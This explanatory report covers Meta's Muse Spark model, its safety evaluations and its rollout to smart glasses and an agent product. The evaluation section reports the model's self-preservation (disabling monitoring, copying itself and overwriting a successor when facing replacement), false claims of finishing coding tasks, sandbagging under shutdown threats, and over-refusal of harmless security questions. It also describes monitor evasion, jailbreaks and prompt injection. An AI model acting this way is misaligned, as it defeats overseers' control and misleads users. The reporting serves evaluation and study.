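Meta rated Muse Spark moderate or lower in the other two areas, mainly because it wasn't capable enough. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, it solved 65.4% at the first attempt, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The security firm Irregular tested it on 27 private challenges that each required a single attacking skill, and it solved 19 of them at least once in 20 attempts. It did not complete any of Irregular's ten longer scenarios, in which an attacker has to move through several connected computers. It got into the first machine in some of them but consistently failed to move on to the next.

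To assess the risk of loss of control, Meta first examined whether Muse Spark could speed up AI research so much that safety testing could no longer keep up. The model earned a medal in 15.8% of its attempts at a set of machine-learning competitions, far below the 60% that Meta treats as a warning sign. It had 24 hours for each task but stopped after about four hours on average.

Meta then tested whether Muse Spark could complete a hidden task without being caught. In SHADE-Arena, a model gets an ordinary task and a hidden one, and a second AI model monitors it for suspicious actions. Muse Spark completed both tasks without detection in 8.8% of runs, and in fewer than 2% when the monitor could also read its reasoning. It often finished the hidden task but submitted its work with the ordinary one incomplete, which lowered its success rate on the ordinary tasks from 81.7% to 49.2%.

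Muse Spark's tendencies were more worrying than its abilities. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception, put Muse Spark in scenarios where its assigned goal conflicted with its developers' wishes and it faced shutdown and replacement. Muse Spark tried to switch off monitoring at what Meta calls "significant rates". When Apollo strongly pressed the model to achieve its goal, it often copied itself to another server and overwrote its successor. The scenarios were artificial and made these actions easy, so they don't show that the model would or could do the same in a real company.

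Meta also used PropensityBench, which measures whether a model chooses a dangerous tool when a safer one is harder to work with. It has 5,874 scenarios and 6,648 simulated tools, according to *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New Multimodal AI Model* (2026), an article from UMIACS, the University of Maryland institute whose researchers co-led the project. The article gives no score for Muse Spark.

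### Honesty, misuse and attacks on the model

The table gives results for the models without Meta AI's filters and instructions. Lower is better except on MASK.

| Test | What it counts | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptionBench | Deceptive behaviour | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 25.7% |
| MASK | Honesty under pressure to lie | 89.1% | 90.3% | 83.4% | 44.1% |
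| ImpossibleBench | Cheating on tasks | 0% | 0% | 2.9% | 11.8% |
| Cyber Misuse | Harmful requests that any standard attack got through | 9.0% | 59.0% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| StrongREJECT v2 | Harmful requests that any attack got through, including adaptive ones | 44.6% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| AgentHarm | Harmful multi-step tasks completed | 26.0% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
| AgentDojo | Successful prompt injections | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
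| Agentic Misalignment | Harmful actions to reach a goal or avoid replacement | 47.7% | 0% | 0% | 51.4% |

Deception here means deliberately misleading someone. Reward hacking, which ImpossibleBench tests for, means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task as intended. Muse Spark did well on tests of both and got a perfect score on ImpossibleBench, but it was not always honest about its coding. When Apollo gave it impossible programming tasks, it falsely claimed to have finished them in up to 30% of cases. Across all of Apollo's tests of this kind, which did not push the model to pursue its goal above all else, it hid or misrepresented something 8% of the time.

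Muse Spark was harder to misuse for cybercrime than the rival models Meta tested. Meta tried each of 600 harmful requests with 22 standard attacks. At least one attack worked for 9.0% of the requests on Muse Spark, compared with 31.7% to 59.0% on the rivals. The rivals' consumer apps may block more attacks than this, because Meta tested the rivals through business services, which can have looser filters.

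A jailbreak is a way of wording a request or steering a conversation so that a model answers a request it should refuse. For StrongREJECT v2, Meta tried increasingly elaborate attacks with each of 202 harmful requests. It began with the plain request, moved on to public templates and then long invented situations, and finished with an AI attacker that could talk to the model for up to five turns and adjust its approach after failed attempts. The score is the share of requests for which at least one attack worked, so the chance that a single attempt succeeds is much lower.

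The finished product, Meta AI, was easier to jailbreak than the model alone. In Thinking mode, it complied with 63% of the jailbreak requests before Meta rewrote some of its hidden instructions and 52% afterward. Meta traced most of the difference between the product and the model to those instructions, which tell the model to be useful in particular ways and make it less likely to refuse. Safeguards can also make a product too cautious. In Instant mode, Meta AI refused 30.3% of harmless questions about computer security, while the model alone refused 11.0%.

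Human attackers had less success than the automated ones. Testers from HandshakeAI attempted 58 attacks on Meta AI, averaging more than an hour and a half each, and nine worked. After Meta made changes, the testers retried 34 approaches that had beaten earlier versions, and two worked. Meta points out that the automated attacks assumed direct access through an API, which the public did not have in April.

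A prompt injection attack puts instructions in material that a model reads while working for a user. A web page or calendar invitation might, for example, contain an instruction to forward the user's email, which a vulnerable model would follow. Muse Spark was the weakest of the four models on two tests of this, AgentDojo and one from the security company Gray Swan. Meta conceded both weaknesses and presented its tests of models with tools as a baseline for later products, because Meta AI could do little in other companies' services at the time. That limited access was a fair reason to release a chat assistant, but it would no longer be one once the assistant could send messages or spend money.

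Muse Spark's 47.7% on Agentic Misalignment deserves more attention than Meta gave it. The test puts a model in charge of some work, gives it a goal or threatens it with replacement, and measures how often it does something harmful. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never chose a harmful action. The Framework's example limit is 50%, so Muse Spark would have passed by 2.3 points. That limit offers little protection, since a model can misbehave in nearly half of these scenarios and still pass.

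### Evaluation awareness

Apollo tested a version of Muse Spark from shortly before the launch and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness that it had observed in any model. Muse Spark often described a scenario as an "alignment trap", set up to tempt it into bad behaviour, and reasoned that it should be honest because it was being tested. This problem affects many of the results above. Meta disclosed Apollo's finding in its launch post but didn't give a percentage.

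A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. In 1,000 tests it recognises 900 and does nothing wrong. It misbehaves in 5 of the other 100, so the measured rate is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. In ordinary use, where it has no test to recognise, it would misbehave 5% of the time, ten times as often as the tests suggested. In general:

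measured rate = (1 − share of tests recognised) × rate of misbehaviour when unaware

The error shrinks when a model recognises fewer tests. If the same hypothetical model recognised only 20% of them, the measured rate would be 4%, fairly close to the true 5%. The accuracy of Muse Spark's test results therefore depends heavily on how often it recognised that it was being tested.

In its follow-up, Meta searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected it was being tested. It found them in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of those from Meta's own unpublished tests. On the chemical and biological tests, the highest figure was 2.1%. This method misses any suspicion that the model does not write down. When Meta asked it directly whether a task was a safety test, Muse Spark correctly identified 43% of the tests overall and 33% of the chemical and biological ones.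 A model may recognize a test when asked without having suspected one unprompted, so the true rate of awareness probably lies between the two sets of figures.

Meta next checked whether the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, and found evidence that it did in 3 of 20 evaluations. Most of these were external tests with public materials, which may have made them easier to recognise. None of them measured dangerous abilities or influenced the decision to release the model. Apollo was more cautious about its own results, saying the model's reasoning made it hard to separate "genuine alignment" from "strategic evaluation gaming".

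A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Meta tested for this by telling Muse Spark that its answers would have consequences. In the mildest version, Meta said the results would inform decisions about the model's future. In the harshest, Meta said it had terminated earlier versions for showing too much expertise and would shut this one down too. Accuracy on the chemical and biological questions fell by two to four percentage points, while accuracy on general knowledge did not change. The share of answers in which the model reasoned about hiding its abilities rose from 2.2% to 15.2%.

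The drop was small and statistically significant in only two of the six sets of questions. Meta tested for sandbagging in chemical and biological risk, where it had already rated Muse Spark high, so a few extra correct answers would not have changed the rating. Sandbagging would have mattered more in cybersecurity, where low scores kept the risk rating at moderate, but Meta did not extend the experiment to hacking tasks.

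Meta decided that evaluation awareness was "not a blocking concern for release". The model rarely voiced suspicion in the tests that determined the release, which measured dangerous abilities and refusals. Its scores also fitted the pattern of comparable models, which makes large-scale deliberate underperformance unlikely. This is a reasonable case for releasing an assistant with few powers, because it rests mostly on what the model could not do. It is much weaker evidence of the model's honesty, and Meta accepts that a sufficiently clever model could make all the results look credible. Knowing about a test may have inflated Muse Spark's good honesty scores, but it would hardly explain a bad score like the 47.7%.

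### Later tests of Contemplating mode and version 1.1

Contemplating mode, which uses parallel agents, had its own assessment on 3 June. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) keeps the same risk levels and relies on the same safeguards. Meta tested it as a text chat without user tools and ran only some of the April tests. Despite its extra reasoning, the mode did worse on some safety measures. It refused 95.4% of the BioTIER requests, down from 98.0%, and its score for honesty under pressure fell from 89.1% to 82.5%.

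In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026), Meta could no longer rule out the high risk level in cybersecurity, and it kept the chemical and biological rating at high. Meta again added safeguards and judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. It also released this version to developers, who could connect it to their own tools, so the attacks on agents tested as a baseline in April were now relevant to real use.

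| Test | Muse Spark, April version | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, solved at first attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| CyberGym, flaws in real software | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| Irregular's multi-computer attacks | 0% | 0.5% |
| StrongREJECT v2, successful jailbreaks | 25.2% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, successful prompt injections | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| Agentic Misalignment, harmful actions | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| MASK, honesty under pressure | 89.1% | 95.7% |
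| Situational awareness | 29.3% | 55.1% |

Version 1.1 was much better at hacking and also much harder to attack. It resisted jailbreaks as well as GPT-5.5, with both scoring 0.5%. The April model's jailbreak score is 25.2% here but 44.6% in the earlier report. Meta seems to have changed the test, so only the two figures in the table are comparable.

The fall from 47.7% to 1.1% on Agentic Misalignment is harder to interpret, because training may have fixed the behaviour or the model may have recognised the test more often. The test is public, and the April model's output had mentioned possible testing about ten times as often on public benchmarks as on Meta's private ones. Version 1.1 also did better on the situational awareness test, which measures how well a model can work out the limits of the computer system it is running in.

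### What the tests mean for the glasses

Meta's April report covers the model in general and Meta AI as a chat product. It has no section on glasses, and none of the benchmarks in its summary tables uses a live camera or a spoken conversation. Meta checked whether Meta AI followed its content rules across different kinds of input and output, but published no figures. Some tests of the finished product used only Thinking mode, although a voice assistant needs quick replies.

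Many of the results should still apply to the glasses. A request for help with a weapon is the same whether someone types it or says it aloud, and glasses without a screen are a poor way to receive long technical instructions. Other risks depend on the device. The camera takes in signs, posters and screens, any of which could carry a prompt injection. Photos can also fail, and someone wearing glasses without a screen can't check whether a photo came out. In one of Meta's tests, models had to answer questions about charts whose images were missing. Muse Spark made something up 35.0% of the time, the lowest rate among the models Meta compared.

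Meta promised further reports if it released the model in "substantially different contexts" that might carry different risks. Its June and July reports covered Contemplating mode and version 1.1, and Meta focused the July assessment on developer access.

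## The change of model on Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses

Most owners of Meta's displayless glasses in the United States and Canada probably got Muse Spark between mid-May and late June 2026. They did not need new hardware, because the model runs on Meta's servers. Meta switched them over gradually, and its announcements give no completion date. Press reports from those weeks conflict on whether the change had happened yet.

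### When the glasses changed over

In its launch post on 8 April, Meta promised Muse Spark for the glasses "in the coming weeks". On 12 May, it updated the post to announce the start of a gradual rollout to both brands of glasses in the two countries, which it expected to take a few weeks. Android Central looked for early signs of the rollout and found only a small Reddit thread, in which one owner had received an update that seemed unrelated. Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026), which list new features by software version, do not mention Muse Spark under version 25, from the week of 14 May.

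UploadVR then reported that Muse Spark would "soon" replace Llama 4. On 11 June, Reeves (2026) wrote in *Meta Quietly Swapped the AI Brain in Its Smart Glasses*, on VR.org, that the assistant was "no longer running on Llama" and dated the change to May. The UploadVR article is undated, but it is a self-described "catch up" piece on the news of recent months and quotes a score for Claude Opus 4.8, which was new at the end of May, so it was probably written in the last days of May or in June. Both articles compare Muse Spark with the same three rivals and give the same reason for the delay on Meta Ray-Ban Display, so one may well draw on the other. Neither describes trying the new model on the glasses.

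A gradual rollout largely explains the disagreement. It started in May, and in early June some owners had the new model while others were still waiting, so "soon" was accurate for the second group. Reeves overstated the change by writing as if it were complete, since Meta had announced it for only two countries and was still within the "few weeks" it had given for the rollout.

The firmest date for the change is 23 June, when Meta (2026) described Muse Spark as "now available" to owners of both brands in the US and Canada. But Meta's release notes list Muse Spark under version 26, whose features were to arrive from the week of 29 June, so some owners may have needed that update to get the new assistant. An entry in the notes can also mark the wider release of a feature that some owners already had. The same notes include conversation focus, which amplifies the voice of the person in front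 of the wearer and which some owners had been trying since February.

The US and Canada are the only countries for which Meta clearly confirmed the change on the older glasses. It is harder to say when other countries followed. The UK edition of Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026) has the same entry for Muse Spark, but neither edition lists the countries it applies to. The model may have been available everywhere, or Meta may equally have reused one text for several countries, so the entry does not show that owners in the UK had Muse Spark in July.

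Meta has been just as vague about which version of Muse Spark the glasses use. The release notes give no version number, and when the model reached Meta Ray-Ban Display in late July, Meta referred only to "our Muse Spark models". Versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 all came out between July and early September. Meta could have moved the glasses to any of them without telling anyone, because the change would happen on its servers. The version matters for accuracy because 1.1 made things up much less often than the April model, but owners have no way of knowing which version they are using.

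### What changed for the wearer

Meta mainly promised that the assistant would understand pictures better. Its April examples came from the phone app, where a user could photograph an airport snack shelf and have Meta AI rank the snacks by protein, or scan a product and ask how it compared with others. Meta said that on the glasses the assistant would "better see and understand the world around you". In its June announcement, Meta also promised better answers about sports scores and local restaurants, and help with calendars and healthy habits.

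The promise is believable, because independent testers had found Muse Spark strong on images, though not with photos taken on glasses.

Some of the features that Meta advertised alongside Muse Spark were already on the glasses, including live AI, which lets a wearer ask about the camera's view in real time. In May, Meta announced that live AI was coming to the phone app and noted that the glasses already had it. Since February, an accessibility feature had also let owners in the US and Canada ask for richer descriptions during a live session. Muse Spark may give better answers in these sessions, but it can't make them last much longer. Meta (2025) said that owners could use live AI for "an hour or two", and that an all-day assistant would depend on improvements in battery use and energy efficiency.

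The glasses also supported back-and-forth conversation before the model changed. In May, Meta advertised that people could interrupt the assistant, change the subject or switch languages while talking to it in the app. Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta HSTN owners in the US and Canada had been able to interrupt it and ask follow-up questions since March, without repeating "Hey Meta" each time. A better model should keep track of long conversations more reliably.

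The claims about speed are weaker than they look. In April Meta made a general promise of a "smarter and faster Meta AI". Its May update promised "faster voice responses in the Meta AI app" and "smarter AI glasses", so the promise of speed applied to the app. Wareable's *Meta uses its own $299 frames to debut the Muse Spark AI* reported that the glasses processed visual questions faster but gave no timings. Reeves sensibly argued that a decent model that replies in two seconds serves wearers better than a brilliant one that takes ten, but those times are only illustrative.

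Even a much faster model would speed up only part of the wait. In simple terms:

total wait = time to capture, send and speak + time the model needs

Suppose a visual question takes five seconds to answer, and the model accounts for two of them. A model twice as fast would cut the wait to four seconds, and even one that answered instantly would leave a wait of three. On a poor mobile connection, data transfer takes longer, and the wearer may not notice any difference between the models.

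In a June hands-on report published by techyes, the reviewer was sceptical of the promised improvement and had only heard at the demonstration that Meta AI would now be "less stiff". Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after test on displayless glasses. In May and June, when only some owners had the new model, two people with the same glasses and phone connection could have asked the same questions about the same objects, side by side, and compared the speed and accuracy of the answers. Outsiders could no longer do this once Meta had switched everyone over, because Meta decides which model answers. Owners' impressions are a poor substitute because version 26 also brought a new photo mode, more languages and a battery saver.

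### An example with two snack bars

Suppose a wearer picks up two protein bars in a shop and asks which is the better value. The figures here are invented.

| | Bar A | Bar B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 60 g | 40 g |
| Protein per bar | 12 g | 10 g |
| Price | $2.40 | $1.80 |
| Protein per 100 g | 20 g | 25 g |
| Price per gram of protein | 20 cents | 18 cents |

Bar A has more protein, but Bar B has more for its weight and costs less per gram of protein. To work this out, the model has to match each number to the correct bar, tell protein apart from sugar, notice that the bars differ in size and do two divisions. It then has to give the result in a sentence or two, because the wearer can't look at a table: "Bar B is slightly better value for protein, though Bar A has more in total." A stronger model is less likely to make a mistake at any of these steps, so one would expect Muse Spark to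 help most here.

How well the model can read packaging still depends heavily on the photo. A full-size picture from the glasses is about 3,000 pixels wide. If it covers 1.5 metres of shelf, a letter 1.5 millimetres high is only three pixels high, which is too few for any model to read. If the wearer moves closer, so that the picture covers only 30 centimetres, the same letter is 15 pixels high and should be legible. Ranking a whole shelf by protein, as in Meta's example, is therefore much harder than comparing two bars held in front of the camera, unless the packets print the figure in large type.

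The protein content is often on the back of the packet, where the camera can't see it. A careful assistant would look the product up or ask the wearer to turn the bar over, but the April version of Muse Spark tended to guess. A wrong guess about the protein in a snack bar hardly matters, but someone with a food allergy should read the packet.

### Meta's own glasses, and the claim that the model was made for wearables

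On 23 June Meta and EssilorLuxottica also introduced Meta Glasses, their first glasses to carry Meta's name instead of Ray-Ban or Oakley. The three designs are the rectangular Adventurer, which comes in two sizes; the Fury, which has a bolder frame; and the slim, oval Meta Glasses by Kylie, a collaboration with Kylie Jenner. According to Wareable, the first two cost $299 and the third costs $399. Dotson (2026), in *Meta ships first smart glasses powered by its Superintelligence Labs' Muse Spark*, put the starting price about $80 below that of the previous Ray-Ban Meta line.

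These displayless glasses have a button that calls up Meta AI, and Meta promises more than eight hours of battery life. Meta called them its first glasses to come with Muse Spark "from day one". *Smart Glasses Without Ray-Ban Branding* reports that the internal specifications match those of the Ray-Ban Meta Optics glasses released in March 2026, apart from a slightly longer battery life, so Muse Spark evidently did not need new hardware.

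Meta said the glasses went on sale in 17 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia. It did not limit its "day one" statement to particular countries, but in the same paragraph it limited Muse Spark on the older glasses to the US and Canada. Read literally, this means that people in Germany who bought Adventurers got Muse Spark, while those with older Ray-Bans still had Llama 4. Meta may have meant this, or it may have had American buyers in mind.

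Meta promised two other improvements that day, but presented them as software updates and did not credit them to Muse Spark. Live translation gained 14 languages, bringing the total to 20. Spoken walking directions, which Meta announced as "coming soon", arrived with version 28, according to Android Central's *Ray-Ban Meta glasses update makes them more useful on the go*. For longer trips, the glasses send driving directions to the phone. Gizmodo's *Meta just made navigation on its smart glasses a lot more useful* explains that before version 28, owners had to start a navigation app on the phone and listen to it over Bluetooth.

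Meta expanded the range again at its Connect conference on 23 September. *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), VR.org's summary of the event, lists a third generation of Ray-Ban Meta at $449, an Adventurer with a simpler charging case at $249, and sales of Meta Glasses in Singapore, South Korea, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates.

In its report on the June launch, Wareable described Muse Spark as "designed natively for wearables". Meta described it more broadly, as "purpose-built for Meta's products" in April and "built specifically for our products" in June. Those products include WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and a website, and the model launched first in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai. Many of the abilities that Meta promoted in April, such as building small websites and games or browsing clothes in a shopping mode, make sense only with a screen. Dotson described Muse Spark as a model built for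 the company's products that also supports its glasses, which is closer to what Meta wrote.

Meta has published nothing to show that it trained the April model, Muse Spark, mainly for wearables or tested it on them before release. It did describe the model as "small and fast by design", and both qualities suit glasses, but they also suit an assistant that has to answer enormous numbers of people cheaply on their phones.

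### What happens to photos and recordings

Muse Spark receives photos and questions by the same route as Llama 4 did, and Meta's announcements of the change contain no new rules for what data the company collects, how long it keeps the data or who may look at it. Meta's privacy notice provides for the default storage and human review of voice recordings, regardless of the model. In the announcements, Meta also does not say whether it uses photos that wearers take for visual questions to train later Muse models.

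The amount of data could still grow. If Meta AI gives better answers, people will probably ask it more questions, and every visual question sends another photo to Meta. Since May, owners in the US and Canada have also been able to have Meta AI read their email aloud. According to Meta's announcement of the Meta AI app, answers in those countries can also draw on users' profile details and the posts they have liked on Facebook and Instagram. This personalisation predates Muse Spark, but Meta plans to extend it by having the assistant cite what people share on Meta's social networks.

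Much of the criticism concerns bystanders. Dotson reports that Wired found Meta quietly testing face-recognition software with its glasses, and that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, verified the finding. Face recognition is a separate project from the change of model, but it would make photos of strangers far more revealing. Analytics Insight's *Meta rolls out Muse Spark AI upgrade for Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses* says more generally that the update leaves concerns about data handling and bystanders unresolved. Meta's safeguards against weapons requests do not protect people who are photographed by someone wearing the glasses.

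Meta responds that its glasses have "clear, easy settings" for sharing and built-in safeguards for people nearby. Version 28 also improved protection against camera tampering. In the hands-on report on techyes, Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables business, compares the worries to those about early smartphones, which he says society eventually resolved. The reporter agrees about smartphones but objects that they had obvious uses that made the loss of privacy seem worthwhile, and that smart glasses don't yet have such uses.

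The objection is a good one, and the comparison has another weakness, which is that only the owner controls the settings. Someone in the background of a photo has no account to adjust and may not know they were photographed. Safeguards on the device can help, provided that people recognise them and owners can't easily get around them.

In September Meta announced Ray-Ban Meta Audio, glasses without a camera that weigh 43 grams and start at $349. *Meta's newest smart glasses ditch the camera to avoid the 'pervert-glasses' tag* (Gangwar, 2026) welcomes the end of what it calls the "privacy nightmare" of cameras on people's temples. The glasses can't photograph strangers, but they also can't answer visual questions, which were the main reason to want Muse Spark on glasses. The voice assistant still needs microphones, so the rules on recordings matter as much as before.

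### The Muse agent

The next change would affect more than the quality of the answers. Schenck (2026) reported in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that Meta opened the Muse agent to iPhone and Android users in the US on 8 September. The agent runs on Muse Spark but is a separate product from Meta AI. A user gives it a task, such as finding a good price or sending an email, and it makes a plan and carries it out once the user approves. A second agent, Sentinel, is meant to stop it from doing anything online that the user has not authorised.

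The agent works on a virtual machine, a software-based computer in Meta's data centres with its own browser and files, so it can continue after the user closes the app. According to Heaney (2026), in *Meta's Smart Glasses Are Getting Its 'Muse' AI Agent*, a glasses wearer would say "Hey Muse", or whatever name they have given the agent, and make a request. The agent would then work in the background and report back when it has finished. Meta's examples include booking appointments, checking flight prices, logging meals and helping to buy a product that the wearer is looking at.

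In the snack bar example, Meta AI would identify which bar was better value, while the Muse agent could also order a box of them, so a mistake would cost money. The agent pays with single-use virtual cards, so it never sees the user's real card number and a dishonest website could not charge the same card again. The cards don't help if the agent buys the wrong thing, and on glasses without a screen, the wearer has to approve the purchase based only on what they hear.

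The agent also has its own privacy terms. According to Heaney, Meta does not use the agent's data for advertising but does use it to train future models unless the user opts out. Each user's virtual machine is isolated from the others, but Meta can access it. Meta promised a confidential version later in 2026 that its staff could not access.

On 23 September, Jane Manchun Wong, who is known for finding unreleased features in apps, published a leaked setup screen that offered the agent as the glasses' default assistant. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Meta is working on making Muse its smart glasses assistant* that the screen labelled the agent a beta and let owners switch back to Meta AI at any time. The agent would be able to book flights, but this early version lacked live AI, navigation, song recognition, and links to the fitness services Strava and Health Connect.

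Meta gave three different time frames for releasing the agent on the glasses. The official one was "in the coming months". At Connect, Zuckerberg said "in the coming weeks", and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said "soon".

There is no sign that the agent had reached the glasses by early December 2026. On 1 December Meta was still advertising Muse Charm, a $299 pocket gadget with a button that calls up the agent, as "the first device made for Muse". This is only weak evidence, since Meta could describe a purpose-built gadget that way even if older glasses had received the agent in an update. But a launch on glasses would have been major news for a product that Meta had demonstrated on stage, and there seems to have been no announcement or press report of one. Ten weeks after Connect, Zuckerberg's "coming weeks" looked optimistic, though a launch could still meet Meta's official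 timeline of "coming months".

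## Why Meta Ray-Ban Display kept Llama 4 longer

Meta Ray-Ban Display were Meta's most expensive glasses, but they got Muse Spark after the cheaper ones. They went on sale in the United States on 30 September 2025 for $799, including the wristband (Meta, 2025). Until late July 2026 they ran on what UploadVR calls "a custom version of Llama 4". Meta gave no reason for the wait in its announcements. UploadVR's reporter thought the screen was the likely cause, because Meta AI has to produce something to see on these glasses as well as something to hear.

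### An answer to see and hear

UploadVR's *Meta Ray-Ban Display Review* is based on almost daily use of the glasses for about a month in late 2025. The assistant showed most answers as text while it also spoke, and it displayed a five-day forecast when asked about the weather. Many answers also use images from the web, according to UploadVR's later article on the change of model. In May 2026 Meta added a visible countdown for timers, detailed cards for places on the map, and a home view of recent conversations with the assistant.

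The screen covers about 14 degrees of the wearer's view in each direction, and only the right eye can see it. The reviewer felt slight eyestrain after looking at it for more than a few seconds, and some people who tried the glasses found it hurt within seconds. Answers therefore need to be short. If someone reads four words a second and wants to look for no more than five seconds, they can read about 20 words, far fewer than a chatbot typically writes on a phone.

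Images in Meta AI's answers would also have to reach the glasses over the Bluetooth link to the phone, which carries all the glasses' internet traffic. The reviewer often waited more than ten seconds for message threads to update, and sometimes more than a minute for photos and videos. He blamed that link for the delays.

### What has to change with the model

Meta has not published the design of the Display's assistant, but such systems tend to work in similar ways. If a wearer asks what a monkey puzzle tree looks like, the model has to determine that a picture would help, write search words for it, and compose a short caption and a spoken sentence. Since the model writes only text, it sends these to the display software in a fixed text format, with one field for the layout, one for the caption and so on. The software then fetches the picture and draws the card.

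A new model may answer questions about trees more accurately and still get the format wrong. The table lists the parts of such a system that depend on how the model tends to respond.

| Part | What can go wrong with a new model |
|---|---|
| Choice of layout | It writes a paragraph where a forecast or a map would be clearer |
| Format | The display software can't read the instructions and shows nothing |
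| Image search | Vague search words bring up the wrong picture |
| Length | The text runs off the screen or takes too long to read |
| Speech | The voice contradicts the card, or reads out a web address |
| Safety filters | The words are harmless but the picture from the web is not |

When engineers switch models, they can keep the speech recognition in the frame, the wristband's gesture controls and the software that draws the cards. They have to rewrite the hidden instructions that list the available layouts, and probably train the new model on examples of good cards. If Meta customised Llama 4 by training it further, it could not copy the resulting changes in the weights to a different model. It could reuse the training examples, but it would have to repeat the training and test everything again.

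The testing matters because small faults add up. Suppose a new model gets the format right 99% of the time, the layout 97%, the picture 95% and the length 98%. If these faults are independent, about 89% of answers (0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.98) would have none of them. Roughly one answer in ten would have a visible fault, although no single part fails more than 5% of the time. On glasses without a screen, the same model would have far fewer ways to fail.

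### Whether the screen caused the delay

UploadVR's explanation is therefore plausible, but it is the reporter's inference, and Meta has not confirmed it. It fits a post from May in which Meta wrote that "visual Meta AI answers see higher engagement rates", though Meta gave no figures. If people use the visual answers more, Meta would want to be sure that a new model did not make them worse.

However, according to Android Central, the assistant's phone app using Muse Spark could already create images or bring up information from the web during a spoken conversation in May. So Meta did not have to invent visual answers for the new model, although it would have had to adapt them to a much smaller screen.

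Muse Spark may also have reached the Display later simply because Meta had other features to release first. Meta updates the Display's software separately from that of its glasses without displays, and the May update alone added group video calls, display recording and expanded walking directions.

The hardware is an unlikely explanation, because Meta AI on the Display also runs on Meta's servers, according to virtual.reality.news.

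### The reviewer's complaints about Meta AI

UploadVR recalled in a later article that Llama 4 "felt like an anchor" on the Display's AI features. In the original review, the reviewer complained about Meta AI without naming its model, and described kinds of failure but gave no examples of questions it got wrong.

The reviewer found the assistant less advanced than OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5, the leading rivals at the time. It sometimes failed to infer what he meant from context. In a hypothetical example, a wearer looks at a restaurant and asks, "Would this be all right for my parents?" A good assistant would consider noise, stairs and the menu, or ask what the parents like, while a weak one might just read out the restaurant's rating. The reviewer also wrote that Meta AI could not reason before answering complex requests, which is consistent with Llama 4, whose released models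 had no reasoning mode.

Occasionally Meta AI failed to answer his question correctly, and he took out his phone to ask another assistant. That is a serious fault in a product meant to keep the phone in the wearer's pocket. He wanted to say "Hey Meta, ask ChatGPT", but Meta did not allow it.

Yet he used the assistant far more on the Display, which kept the weaker Llama 4 longest, than on ordinary Ray-Ban Meta glasses. He disliked saying "Hey Meta" in public, and on the Display he could instead call up the assistant by double-tapping the side of his index finger with his thumb.

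Muse Spark could plausibly help with the first two complaints. It is less certain to help with the third, because it can reason before it answers but may not have time to do so on glasses. Other problems were unrelated to the model. The reviewer could get text without a spoken reply only by turning the volume to zero. Walking directions worked in only 28 cities, and live translation covered four languages. Meta has since fixed much of this without a new model. It says that by July 2026 the glasses gave walking directions in every US city and translated 20 languages.

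### The promise for the summer

On 23 June 2026, Meta introduced its $299 glasses with Muse Spark "from Day 1", while the Display, which cost $500 more, still used Llama 4.

On 12 May, as it began rolling out Muse Spark on the displayless glasses, Meta promised the model for the Display "this summer". It repeated the promise in its post marking six months of the product.

Meta kept that promise in the United States. On 27 July, according to Virtual.reality.news, it announced that an update including Muse Spark was starting to reach owners there that day. Android Authority's *Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses are getting smarter* (2026), published two days later, identifies the update as version 127, and Tech2 (2026) describes it as the rollout Meta had promised for the summer. The Display began to receive Muse Spark just under 11 weeks after the glasses without displays did, but only about five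 weeks after Meta had described the model as available on those glasses. Some Display owners will have waited longer, since the update was gradual and Meta gave no end date.

The update's availability outside the United States is less clear. Meta announced it for owners in the US, but in the same post offered one of its features to testers in Canada as well. At its Connect conference in September, Meta announced more features for the Display, including support for holographic avatars, and said it would begin selling the glasses in five new markets in the autumn (Washenko, 2026, *Meta Ray-Ban Display getting feature updates including holographic avatar support*). It is unclear from the July announcement which model buyers in those markets would get.

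Meta promised "smarter answers" and a clearer understanding of what the wearer is looking at. In its examples, a wearer asks whether a food is a good source of fibre, or looks for a coffee shop with good wifi. Meta also mentioned weather, stocks and calendar information on the screen, but according to its release notes, the Display already had widgets for all three in March, when it still ran on Llama 4.

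The feature for testers in the US and Canada may matter more to people who dislike talking to their glasses. Testers can double-tap with the thumb, choose "Write" and trace a question with a finger on any surface while the wristband picks up the movements. This lets them ask questions silently. The reviewer had also wanted silent answers, which Meta did not mention.

Android Authority's report relies on Meta's description of the new model and includes no test of it. A useful test would repeat the kinds of questions that made UploadVR's reviewer go back to using his phone, and check whether both the words and the cards on the screen were correct.

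### The glasses with Gemini

UploadVR's article on the change of model named Google as the main threat. Google was preparing glasses with the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster, and its Gemini models were far ahead of Llama 4. The reviewer of the Display had earlier said that, whatever the AI model, he found it hard to imagine not switching to the first glasses that combined a screen with Google Maps.

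Izadi (2026) explained in *Intelligent eyewear is coming this fall* on 19 May that Google planned audio glasses, which answer by voice, and display glasses, which also show information. Only the audio glasses had a release date, "later this fall", and they would compete mainly with Ray-Ban Meta and Meta's $299 glasses rather than the Meta Ray-Ban Display. Someone who wanted a screen could buy the Display or wait for Google's display glasses, which had no release date.

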